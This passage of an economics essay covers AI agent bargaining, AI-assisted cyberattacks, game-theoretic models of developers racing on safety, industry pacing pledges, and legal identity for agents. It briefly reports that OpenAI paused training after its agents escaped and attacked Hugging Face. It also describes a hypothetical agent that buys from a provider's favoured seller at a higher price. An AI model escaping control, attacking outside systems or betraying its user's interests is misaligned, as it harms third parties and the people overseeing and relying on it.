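Krier accepts that assigning the starting rights is "a constitutional choice, not a technicality". In his example, a poor farmer sells pollution rights cheaply because he needs cash, so the result reflects his poverty as well as the value of clean air. People also tend to demand more for giving up a right than they would pay to get it. Krier would start from the rights that existing law recognizes and change them through democratic politics, with agents that help citizens take part. For some community decisions, he wants equal votes instead of prices.

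Krier discussed the difficulty further with the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin in their podcast episode *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*. He suggested that a noise curfew could set when the right passes from the host to the neighbor, so that the neighbor pays for quiet before 11 p.m. and the host pays to make noise after it. Benzell then asked about an office neighbor who doesn't shower. Krier leaned towards the man's freedom, arguing that a bad smell does no harm, but Fradkin replied that it certainly harmed him. An AI agent can't settle whether the smell counts as a harm by conveying how strongly each of them feels.

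Krier also concedes that agents need computing power, setup and privacy protection, though he expects work that now costs $10,000 in legal fees to cost pennies. Enforcing a tiny contract may cost more than the contract is worth, so he suggests automatic escrow and reputation systems. He says poorer people could receive vouchers or a basic agent, much as defendants receive a public defender. Constant renegotiation of property would discourage investment, so he thinks the basic rules should stay fixed. On the podcast he called cheap negotiation at scale "a big assumption".

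Better AI agents may also win better deals. Krier described an Anthropic experiment in which employees let AI models trade household goods for them. By his account, people with more capable models did better, and those with weaker ones were happy because they did not realize what they had missed. He expects the advantage to shrink as models improve. That may be true of parking disputes, but it is less plausible when residents face a company with a lot of money at stake.

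Krier would have the state define property, enforce contracts through courts, keep criminal law and constitutional rights, and forbid actions that create catastrophic risks. A person who wants to release a pathogen, he writes, "is not a market participant to be bargained with". He rejects both central control of AI and the hope of doing without the state. His proposal argues for fewer detailed rules about harms that people can price, so it gives little support to the claim that AI needs no public rules.

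### The Coasean Singularity

Fradkin also co-authored a more cautious study of the same idea. In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to reduce transaction costs dramatically, mainly in consumer markets such as housing, jobs and shopping. People settle partly because their time is scarce, while an agent can start early, negotiate with many sellers at once and carry on for months. This ought to help people who already want to trade, but the study offers much less to those harmed by a trade between others.

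It also describes how low transaction costs create externalities of their own. An applicant gains from having an agent write a tailored letter for every vacancy, but when everyone does this, employers receive so many applications that they find it harder to choose. A reader of Krier's essay made a similar objection on the Cosmos Institute's site, arguing that some transaction costs are useful because the effort of overcoming them shows a person is serious. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to bring such costs back, for instance by charging for each post. They also point to Cloudflare, a web traffic company that lets websites charge AI agents for each page they fetch. This is close to a Pigouvian tax, except that a private company collects it.

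The two accounts disagree about how loyal agents will be to their users. Krier expects competition to eliminate agents that don't serve their owners, because switching will cost almost nothing. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish an agent that users bring with them from one that a shopping site supplies. The site's agent may work better there, but it may also steer users towards what the site's owner wants to sell and make it harder for them to leave. They also note that an agent can misunderstand complicated preferences. Few people have a settled price for a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, so an agent that bargains over such a risk may have to guess. Shahidi and colleagues leave the net effect on welfare as an open empirical question.

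### Which harms bargaining could price

Bargaining has the best prospects where the parties can identify each other, measure the harm soon after it happens, and check whether both sides kept the deal. Money also has to be an adequate remedy. Harms from AI vary a great deal on these points:

| Harm to outsiders | Could agents price it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents overload a website with traffic | Yes | The site can count visits and refuse those that don't pay |
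| A data center disturbs its neighbors | Mostly | The neighbors are few and known, though one may hold out |
| A developer trains a model on writers' work without paying | Partly | Many works have known owners, but the law must first settle who holds the right |
| A fraudster clones a stranger's voice | Hardly | Nobody knows the victim in advance, and the fraudster hides |
| Someone uses a model to start a pandemic | No | Nobody could pay adequate compensation, and many victims could not receive it |

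For the first few harms in the table, agents might well replace clumsy rules. Even then, the parties need property and contract law to settle whom an agent represents and whether its promises bind anyone. People who favor AI safety laws worry most about the harms at the bottom of the table, and easier bargaining does little to prevent those.

### AI-assisted cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are the clearest current case of AI harming people who never bought it. On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a warning titled *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using software designed for testing a company's own defenses, and running it on cheap open models or on models they accessed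 through illegal resellers. These tools search exhaustively, learn from failed attempts and cost little. Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that security companies see the same trend.

In *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026; roughly, "Recent trends in personal data leaks from unauthorized access"), Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission counts 166 reports in April, 303 in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October. The daily rate in October was about five times September's. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) compares these figures with 1,256 reports in the whole previous fiscal year. The 260 million in its title is about twice Japan's population because many people appear in several leaks.

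The Commission's table doesn't show how many attackers used AI. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) attributes many of the attacks to AI tools, but the figures are preliminary, and a company and its contractor may both report the same breach. The timing fits the British warning, so AI is a likely cause of much of the rise, though its share isn't established.

Private bargaining can do little to prevent cyberattacks that use AI models. A company can't negotiate with an attacker before an attack, because neither knows it will have to deal with the other, and paying afterwards means paying a ransom. Potential victims could in theory pay developers to make their models worse at hacking. But attackers can choose among many models, so the victims would have to pay every developer whose model was good enough for an attack, and each developer could hold out for more.

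Victims can do much to protect themselves. The NCSC found no new kinds of weakness in the attacks and thought that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, blamed weaknesses that organizations had tolerated for too long, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. AI also helps defenders by finding flaws for software makers to fix. As Coase would have recognized, the person who suffers a harm may be the one who can avoid it most cheaply. But demand for protection may exceed supply for a while. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, reports that some firms are refusing work, though others dispute that there is a general shortage.

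Poor security creates an externality too. When a retailer skimps on it, customers lose control of their data, and they usually can't inspect a shop's defenses before buying. Andrei and Garlappi propose a system of payments for such cases. Each company receives or pays:

(*a* − *A*) × *p*

Here *a* is the company's own effort on security, *A* is the average across companies, and *p* is a price that rises when overall security turns out worse than expected. If companies spend $1 million on average and *p* is 0.5, a company that spends $1.4 million receives $200,000, and one that spends $600,000 pays $200,000. The payments cancel out across companies. The regulator has to set a goal and know how effort affects overall security, but it doesn't need each company's private knowledge. The scheme therefore fits Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge better than a fixed tax does. It still requires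 a public authority to make companies take part, and auditors who can tell useful security work from waste.

The Chinese AI company Moonshot has reduced a risk to outsiders without such a scheme. It removed cyberattack material from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model to limit misuse, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The change lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot could lose customers who want a model for security work, so this is evidence against the view that developers ignore everyone but their customers. But the previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement and released the rest. It made the weights public on November 4, as Sebastian Raschka noted in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), so attackers can now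 run the model on their own computers.

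## Competition between developers and spending on safety

When Moonshot cut cyberattack material from its training data, its model lost an ability that a rival could keep and sell. The competition that is supposed to make companies correct their mistakes can also put careful companies at a disadvantage. Safety work takes money, computing power and time, and a developer that does less of it can release a stronger model sooner. Customers who can't judge how safe that model is may then buy it instead of a more careful company's.

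### A game between two developers

Suppose two developers each decide whether to be careful or to cut safety work, and their profits depend on both decisions:

| | B is careful | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 6 each | A earns 2, B earns 9 |
| **A cuts safety** | A earns 9, B earns 2 | 3 each |

If B is careful, A earns 9 by cutting and 6 by being careful. If B cuts, A earns 3 by cutting and 2 by being careful. A therefore earns more by cutting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both cut and earn 3 each, although each would earn 6 if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

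Neither firm has made a mistake that the market could correct. Both know they would do better if both were careful, but if only one becomes careful, its profit falls from 3 to 2.

Developers compete over many releases, however, so each can punish the other later. Suppose each firm stays careful until it sees the other cut, and then cuts in every later round. Let δ be the weight a firm gives to the next round's profit compared with this round's. Staying careful forever is worth 6/(1 − δ). Cutting now earns 9 at once and 3 in each later round. Care pays at least as well when:

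6/(1 − δ) ≥ 9 + 3δ/(1 − δ)

This simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. A firm that values a dollar of next round's profit at 90 cents easily meets the condition, so two rivals can keep each other careful without a regulator. This supports the spontaneous order argument but doesn't guarantee care, because both firms will still cut if each expects the other to. Each firm must also be able to see what the other is doing. If a firm can cut for two rounds before its rival notices, the minimum δ rises to about 0.71.

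Cooperation also depends on the firms expecting another round. If both know which release will be the last, neither can punish the other afterwards, so both cut safety spending. Safety spending in the previous round then earns no reward either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. An uncertain ending does less damage to cooperation, but if a firm gives the next round a weight of 0.9 and sees a 50% chance of each round being the last, its effective weight is only 0.45.

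A decisive lead has a similar effect. Let *w* be the chance that one round of cutting puts a firm permanently ahead, so that it earns 9 in every later round whatever its rival does. Care now requires:

δ ≥ 0.5/(1 − *w*)

If the chance of a permanent lead is 20%, the required weight on future profit is 0.625. At 50% or more, no firm is patient enough, because even a small preference for profit now leads it to cut safety spending. In AI, a small lead might become permanent because models increasingly help to build their successors.

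### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of a single race with a decisive prize, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster.

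A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between them. At *e* = 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is:

1 − μ/(*en*)

The chance is zero once μ reaches *en*, because skill then matters so much more than speed gained by taking risks that nobody skimps. With μ = 2 and *e* = 1, the formulas for the three cases in the paper give these chances of disaster:

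| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

In the model, having more teams usually makes the race more dangerous, and so does having more information. When capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level equals its lead divided by *e*, the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, a leader only 0.1 ahead accepts a 90% chance of disaster to stay in front, while one that is far ahead can be more careful.

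Armstrong and colleagues found exceptions to both results. If skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability, adding teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. When enmity and the importance of skill are both low, public information can be safer than private information.

Both main results count against the expectation that more rivals and better information will make AI safer. But the model has no customers and ends after one release, so nobody can learn from a mistake or punish a careless developer.

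### Newer models of the race

Economists have since added some of what that model left out. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at a wide range of mental work. In their model, when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they spend less of it on safety and more on speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off, because they would be worse off still if a rival reached it first.

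Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, works out how much risk reduction a developer would demand in return for a month's delay. His model has *N* identical developers. A rule that slows all of them together is worth accepting for another month if the month reduces cumulative risk by at least *r*, the monthly discount rate. A developer that decides alone will accept the month only if the reduction is at least:

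*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

The first term is larger than *r* because each developer bears only one *N*th of the risk that its own speed adds, and the rest falls on the other developers as an externality. The second term represents the fear of losing the race, where π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner and κ measures how much arriving a month earlier improves a developer's odds. With three developers, *r* = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, a developer acting alone requires a reduction of about 8.3% to accept a month's delay, 33 times the reduction required under the common rule.

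In Gan's main scenario, racing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% risk of catastrophe along the way. The best common rule lengthens the period to 69 months and cuts the risk to 6%. The risk from racing is 53% with two developers and 81% with four.

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario and chose κ so that the developers would race at the assumed speed. If the risk starts at 25% instead, the common rule cuts it to about 4%. Comparing racing with a common rule is therefore more informative than either number alone.

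One of Gan's results lends some support to open development. If every developer published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would voluntarily slow to the pace of the common rule. Real companies publish late and keep some research private, so they would still have a reason to race.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents the most encouraging model for self-regulation. Two firms choose how fast to improve their AI models while safety research advances at its own steady rate. If the better AI model gets ahead of safety research, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm can see what the other does and respond.

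Whether the firms slow down depends on how dangerous racing is to them. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, β the rate at which it shrinks as its rival's capability grows, and *g* the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed. The firms can't sustain a safe pace if the disaster rate is below (1 − *g*)(α − β). Above (1 − *g*)α, they can sustain one, and racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, those limits are 0.5 and 1. At disaster rates between the limits, either outcome can last, so two firms may go on racing even though both would prefer to slow down together.

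Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that hides its newest model can build up a lead before its rival responds. This is compatible with the earlier finding that information is dangerous, which came from a model of a single race. There, a leader uses information to decide how much safety to sacrifice. Firms in a continuing race can also use it to catch and punish a rival that cheats.

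A philosophy teacher's post, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* (2026), disputes the usual description of the race and invites readers to enter their own estimates of the chance of doom. Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma does depend on such estimates. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to countries, and assumes that a country that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. At that risk, racing is a bad bet even for a selfish country if coming second is nearly as good as winning.

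Self-interest can therefore make competitors cautious, but only about dangers that threaten them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster that killed many strangers but left both firms in business would not deter either firm.

### Miller's case against his own side

The economist James Miller, who trained at the University of Chicago and wrote a free-market textbook, reached a similar view without a formal model. He argues that if AI smarter than humans would endanger humanity, even people who usually defend markets should worry that markets are leading towards it.

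Miller starts with a noisy bakery and makes the problem harder one step at a time. The neighbors can bargain with the baker over noise. Smoke across a whole city affects too many people for that, but even an imperfect government can measure the smoke and limit it. Limiting pollution of the whole planet requires countries to agree. If the damage comes later than the benefits, politicians have a reason to put off acting. Finally, Miller supposes that people disagree about whether the pollution is harmful and that politicians don't understand how it works. Miller thinks the risk from AI combines all of these difficulties with trillions of dollars of possible profit.

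Competition also weakens individual conscience, in his account. A company that slows down expects a rival to overtake it, and an engineer who resigns expects the company to hire a replacement. Even someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone can therefore justify staying in the job.

His argument counts against governments almost as much as against markets, since most of its steps describe things governments do badly. It also depends on the danger being real, which he assumes. He suggests letting AI companies collude to slow the race, a remedy free-market economists normally oppose. He concedes that the companies would make higher profits and innovate less, and that they might become dangerously powerful.

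### Anthropic's promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew the kind of promise that these models predict a company will struggle to keep. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the company's safety policy, from 2023, committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its AI systems reached the next level of capability. The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations if its rivals do not.

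The policy describes the reason as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

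Anthropic also made some commitments that apply only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. This resembles how firms sustain care in the repeated game, with each staying careful as long as the other does. The approach depends on Anthropic's ability to check what its rivals do.

The change fits the models well but doesn't prove them. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it gave up the promise in anticipation of pressure. A company that just wanted more freedom could have given the same reasons. In either case, customers and rivals did not make Anthropic keep the promise.

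### The employees' letter and Amodei's proposals

On July 28, 2026, employees of several leading developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Mowshowitz reprints it with 1,224 signatures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The letter describes each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing that work, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

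OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Its signers included OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive, but only a small minority of staff signed. One early count, using employee numbers from LinkedIn, found that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff had signed. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the letter understated the danger. Other critics saw a profit motive behind it or considered it a step towards international tyranny.

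The signers are well placed to know what pressure their employers feel. Still, OpenAI slowed down alone that month. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had to pause training because its agents had escaped and attacked Hugging Face. So a developer can stop without waiting for its rivals, at least after an accident has alarmed it.

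Anthropic's Dario Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. On September 29, the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a safety pact. The companies agreed to internal controls, a team to check them, outside auditors and oversight by an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. Gan therefore expects them to keep racing as fast as before, though the audits could still reduce the risk.

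In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei asked for legislation based on five principles:

- developers must assess the risks of their models;
- outsiders must test and audit those models;
- independent evaluators must work inside the companies;
- speed limits must prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement;
- governments must be able to pace the most advanced development.

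He suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes stopping or pausing altogether because he considers it infeasible and thinks authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, a post for the conservative *National Review*, Terry (2026) wrote that the November proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Critics of pacing, including the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz and the writer Cory Doctorow, had already warned of regulatory capture, saying that intervention might mainly protect established companies. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thought legislation would become more likely when Democrats take control of Congress in January, though the White House might resist.

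### How competition might reward care

Amodei calls the race to the bottom "very real", but he also believes that competition can improve safety. He calls this the "Race to the Top" and compares it to Smith's invisible hand. When recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the press. This is his own account of a strategy that helps his company hire.

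The two-firm game shows how large the reward has to be. Suppose a firm that cuts safety loses *x* because recruits and customers avoid it. If *x* is more than 3, a firm earns more by being careful whatever its rival does, and the dilemma disappears. If *x* is less than 1, both firms still cut safety. In between, each firm earns more by doing the opposite of its rival. At *x* = 2, a firm facing a careful rival earns 7 by cutting safety and 6 by being careful, while a firm facing a careless rival earns 1 by cutting safety and 2 by being careful. The market then settles with one careful firm and one careless one. That would be a reasonable outcome for many products, because buyers could choose, but it is a poor one if the careless firm's model can harm everybody.

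Developers also have a reason to care about one another's safety, because an accident at one can bring lawsuits, new laws and public hostility on all of them. But wanting a rival to be careful doesn't make it careful, and a firm gains little from its own care if it will suffer for the rival's accident anyway. In Gan's main scenario, the prize for arriving first outweighs this shared risk. Without the prize, the shared risk would be enough to slow the developers a great deal, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%.

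Being first may be worth less than developers think. If rivals can copy a new model within months, a lead is worth little, and developers have less reason to cut corners to get one. In the same scenario, halving the value of arriving early reduces the risk from 75% to 49%. But short leads also keep rivals close together, and in the race that Armstrong and colleagues describe, a leader takes the fewest precautions when a rival is just behind.

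Advocates of restraint face a harder objection, which is that a careful developer may hand the lead to a careless one by slowing down. Axios reports that American companies and officials worry most about China, whose openly available models are catching up. Gan's figures only partly support this objection. When one of his three developers almost stops its research, the others also cut theirs, from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what the common rule achieves.

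But Gan assumes that all developers are equally dangerous. Anthropic's argument for staying in the race requires it to be safer than whoever would take its place. Every developer can believe this about itself, and if they all do, none will slow down. OpenAI tried to solve this problem in advance by promising in its charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead (*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025). But OpenAI would have to judge whether a rival was careful enough to deserve that help.

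### Agreements among developers

A binding agreement would let the developers escape the two-firm dilemma and earn 6 each, but they would still choose the level of safety that was best for themselves. Suppose a further safeguard would cost each firm 1 and spare outsiders a loss of 10. Society would gain 8, but the firms would lose 2 between them, so they would leave the safeguard out. Gan makes the same reservation about his common rule, which maximizes the developers' own returns and ignores the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

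Competition law may also prevent developers from agreeing to slow down, since it exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, expected a coordinated slowdown to raise antitrust issues. The signers of the White House accord plan to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the law firm Crowell & Moring has warned that this may raise antitrust concerns too. The Justice Department judges some joint research and standard-setting case by case, weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. Gan thinks a pact on safety standards or the pace of research is easier to defend than one on prices or output, but he doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless. Developers that want to slow down together without a regulator may still need the government's permission.

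## Property, contract and legal identity for AI agents

Developers compete to sell AI models, which customers increasingly use to trade. An AI agent can already find a product, negotiate a price and pay while its user does something else. Nobody plans this trade as a whole, so a spontaneous order might grow from it, but only with defined property, enforceable contracts, liability for harm and parties who can find one another. Present law meets these conditions fairly well when one person's agent buys from a known shop, and less well when agents hire other agents.

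### One purchase through three agents

Suppose a music teacher tells her AI agent to buy 40 folding chairs for a recital, for at most $1,200. Her agent hires a sourcing agent that another company runs. The sourcing agent orders 40 children's chairs from a wholesaler's sales agent for $1,000. The price is within her limit and the wholesaler delivers what the order describes, but her audience can't use the chairs. If they resell for $400, somebody has to bear a loss of $600.

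This kind of delegation is spreading. Srinivasan (2026) describes systems in which one agent splits a request into parts and passes them to specialist agents, often from other companies, and argues that emerging liability rules assume that only one agent is involved.

The three agents never own the chairs or the money, because the law doesn't recognize software as an owner. If the order binds the teacher, she owns the chairs and the wholesaler keeps the $1,000. If it doesn't, the wholesaler still owns the chairs and owes her a refund.

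The order may well bind her. Forty-nine US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law on electronic contracts. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* explains that under this law two electronic agents can probably make a binding contract even if no human reviews it. The act also lets individuals cancel a purchase if they had no chance to prevent or correct an error, and sellers can't remove that right in their terms. This right might not help the teacher, because the act's wording covers errors an individual makes when dealing with someone else's electronic agent, and here a subcontractor's software made the error.

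Her other defense is that the sourcing agent had no authority to buy children's chairs for her. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) explains that under agency law, which governs people who act for others, an agent's authority includes whatever the agent reasonably understands the task to require. A human buyer who knew about the recital would have ordered chairs for adults. Human agents also pay when they exceed their authority. In the paper's example, an agent with a $100 limit who spends $150 owes the $50 difference. A human agent who hires a subagent is normally responsible for the subagent's work too. Software has no money and can't be held responsible, so the loss falls on the teacher or on one of the companies.

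Courts have so far treated software as a tool of whoever uses it. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, discusses two cases. A Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its website's chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), trading programs in Singapore had exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate. The court considered what the programmer knew when he wrote the program, found that he had not set out to exploit a mistake, and let the trades stand. That test suits a program with fixed rules, but it is much harder to apply to a language model, whose developer doesn't know what prices it will later offer.

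| Who sues | Whom | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The wholesaler, if the teacher stops payment | The teacher | It must find her and show that the sourcing agent could bind her |
| The teacher | The company that supplies her agent | Its terms may disclaim mistakes, though courts may refuse to enforce an extreme disclaimer |
| The teacher | The company that runs the sourcing agent | She may have no contract with it, and it can blame a vague instruction from her own agent |
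| The teacher | The wholesaler | It delivered what the order described |

A court could resolve the dispute, but few people would sue over $600, because the case may cost more than the chairs. The teacher would more likely ask her bank or card company to reverse the payment, but the rules for that are also unsettled. According to Total Retail's *Agent Provocateur*, the US regulation on electronic transfers offers no clear framework for an agent that orders the wrong item or quantity.

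### Hadfield's proposal to register agents

Every claim in the table assumes that the person suing can find the other party. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) gives the example of a bank's payment agent dealing with a corporate customer's treasury agent. Digital keys show that each agent has technical access, but the limits on its authority are in documents and separate systems that neither agent can read at the time of payment. No register links either agent to its company. A bank and its customer can sort out a mistake by telephone, but parties with no existing relationship may not know whom to call.

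When a human buyer hides whom he is buying for, the law protects the seller by making the buyer personally liable. A seller has no such protection when the buyer is an anonymous program. Riedl and Desai call this the disclosure problem and want developers to train AI agents to reveal whom they represent.

Hadfield, who also proposed the registry of frontier models, wants governments to register agents. As an example of what an agent might soon do, she cites a test proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, in which an AI system has to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website. Such an agent would sign supply contracts, rent warehouses and hire people, often without its user knowing the details, and anyone it cheated would need to know where to send legal papers.

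A company that does business in a US state must register an address and a person who accepts legal documents for it, so a creditor doesn't have to track down the shareholders. Hadfield would similarly have the law give each AI agent a registered identity that is public, durable and traceable. If legislators made users or developers liable for their agents, the register would show which person or company to sue. If legislators instead let agents own property and be sued, the register would also list each agent's assets, and the agent would need enough money or insurance to pay claims.

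Enforcement would work as in her model registry, with businesses checking an agent's registration before dealing with it and regulators able to revoke it. This gives honest traders a reason to register. It does much less to stop an agent that breaks into computers, since the victim never agrees to deal with the agent.

Agents are also harder to count than companies because they can copy themselves, run thousands of instances at once and disappear. To address this problem, *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which AI systems would run and humans would own. An A-corp would have to disclose its owners and could hold property, make contracts and appear in court (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, 2026). It would also hold the computing power its agents need to operate, so a court could seize it without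 first deciding which copy was at fault.

### Agent markets by design

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) think identity is only one of many things an agent market needs. They call a market intentional if someone sets it up for a purpose, and spontaneous if it grows as people adopt agents. A market is also permeable if trouble inside it spreads to the rest of the economy, and impermeable if it doesn't. They expect the present course to produce a vast, spontaneous and permeable market, and they want people to design a safer one before that happens.

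One of their reasons is speed. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, automated trading helped drive US share prices down and back up within about half an hour. Agents that negotiate thousands of deals a minute could cause similar trouble in other markets before anyone understood what was happening. Another reason is that no single company can decide how closely the agent economy connects to everything else, because that depends on what all the other companies do.

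Their design includes:

- a lasting digital identifier for each agent;
- credentials that a third party signs, such as a marketplace's confirmation that a seller has completed its past orders;
- automated overseers that can flag suspicious trades as they happen;
- a second automated stage that can freeze an account while it gathers evidence;
- human experts for the hardest cases;
- records that nobody can alter afterwards.

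In the teacher's case, the records would show which agent changed "folding chairs" to "children's chairs", but a court would still have to decide who should pay.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) assumes that businesses will use many cheap specialist agents instead of one that does everything, because the best models are expensive and, as Hayek argued, knowledge is dispersed. Together, these agents might do what none can do alone. For example, one could collect company filings, another extract the figures and a third analyze them. Such a network could gradually reach AGI-level abilities without anyone having built or tested it as a single system. Krier, who argued for bargaining between personal agents, is a co-author.

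The paper proposes four layers of defense: market rules, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. Its market rules would link every agent to a verified legal owner and halt trading when activity became dangerously fast. Agents would also have to deposit a bond before risky work and would lose it if an overseer found malice or negligence. If an agent could gain $1,000 by cheating and the overseer would catch it 20% of the time, the bond would have to exceed $5,000 to make cheating unprofitable. Honest agents would have to tie up the same amount, which would be hard on small firms.

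The paper argues that these rules are unlikely to develop by themselves, because safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, and customers who can't tell which agents are safer won't pay extra for them, as in Akerlof's used-car market. It also suggests charging agents for harm to others. An agent that fills a shared database with text that is 95% redundant would pay a high fee, because it makes every other agent's searches worse.

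Someone has to set the fee, which raises the knowledge problem again. *Distributional AGI Safety* concedes that accurately pricing the risks of complex actions may be beyond present abilities. It also acknowledges that a sealed market would be safe but useless, and that a powerful group, or the agents themselves, might capture the central machinery. Under its proposal, publicly licensed auditors and insurers could do some of the enforcement, so government would not have to run everything.

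### What private companies already supply

Companies are building parts of this infrastructure without waiting for a law. Google and others have published protocols that let agents find one another, show what their users have authorized, and make payments. Obadia (2026), of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public research funder, shares Krier's expectation that AI agents will sharply cut transaction costs. If so, agents may be able to check credentials and compare reputations in cases where doing so would have been far too expensive for people.

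A designed protocol is compatible with spontaneous order, since Hayek accepted that such an order could rest on rules somebody wrote. Free-market economists can like these designs too, and Marginal Revolution's *Séb Krier, continued* calls *Distributional AGI Safety* "some of the most important work of our time". The disagreement is mainly about who should write the rules and whether anyone may refuse them.

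Private suppliers have good commercial reasons to prevent botched purchases, because angry customers leave and disputed payments cost money. They also have legal reasons. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that companies add confirmation prompts and purchase limits partly because customers could legally cancel a purchase if they had no chance to correct errors. Counting these features as evidence of what a market would do without law is therefore misleading.

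Agent providers also have their own interests. Riedl and Desai imagine an agent that finds an item at $425 but buys it at $450 because its provider has a deal with the more expensive seller. A human agent who did this would breach a duty of loyalty, but it is unclear whether the provider of a software agent owes the same duty. FBT Gibbons, an American law firm, asks whether payment networks and large platforms are becoming the market's regulators before courts and legislators act. Merchants who dislike their rules may have no alternative.

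Hadfield accepts that private registers could handle relations between their own members, but she thinks they can't handle relations with outsiders or with agents that belong to competing registers. If the teacher, the sourcing company and the wholesaler all belong to one register, that register can settle the dispute over the chairs. But a stranger whose data the sourcing agent leaked has never agreed to the register's rules.

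### Disputed property

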